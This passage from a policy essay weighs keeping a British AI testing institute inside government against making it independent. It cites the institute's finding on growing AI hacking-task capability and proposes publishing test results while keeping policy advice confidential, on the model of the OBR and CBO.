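The British institute's record is the best argument for leaving a testing body inside a department. Ministers set it up in months, whereas recent American contract laboratories have taken about 18 months to establish. The institute has offered unusually high pay for the civil service, and a minister who values its work can make the case to the Treasury for such exceptions.

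It also has influence. In September 2026, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the institute had found that the length of hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He used this finding to explain why the government needed better ways to understand and control AI. On 29 November the institute wrote directly to the prime minister, whose office published the letter the next day. A separate body with the same evidence might have struggled to get a meeting.

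Supporters of separation can reply that closeness to ministers helps only when ministers want to listen, and they do not seem to have listened when the American centre tested Fable. The British institute's advantages come from regular contact with ministers, which it could keep without letting them control its reports. OBR staff work closely with Treasury officials before each Budget, yet the Treasury cannot stop them from publishing. Parliament could leave the institute's evaluators in their present offices, with the same pay and clearances, and give the director the final say over publication.

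This reply seems right about most of the advantages, but it underestimates the risk that ministers will be less willing to ask a difficult question if they know the answer will become public. As a compromise, the institute could adapt the Congressional Budget Office's practice by keeping its advice on unannounced policies confidential but publishing its test results on every leading model after release.
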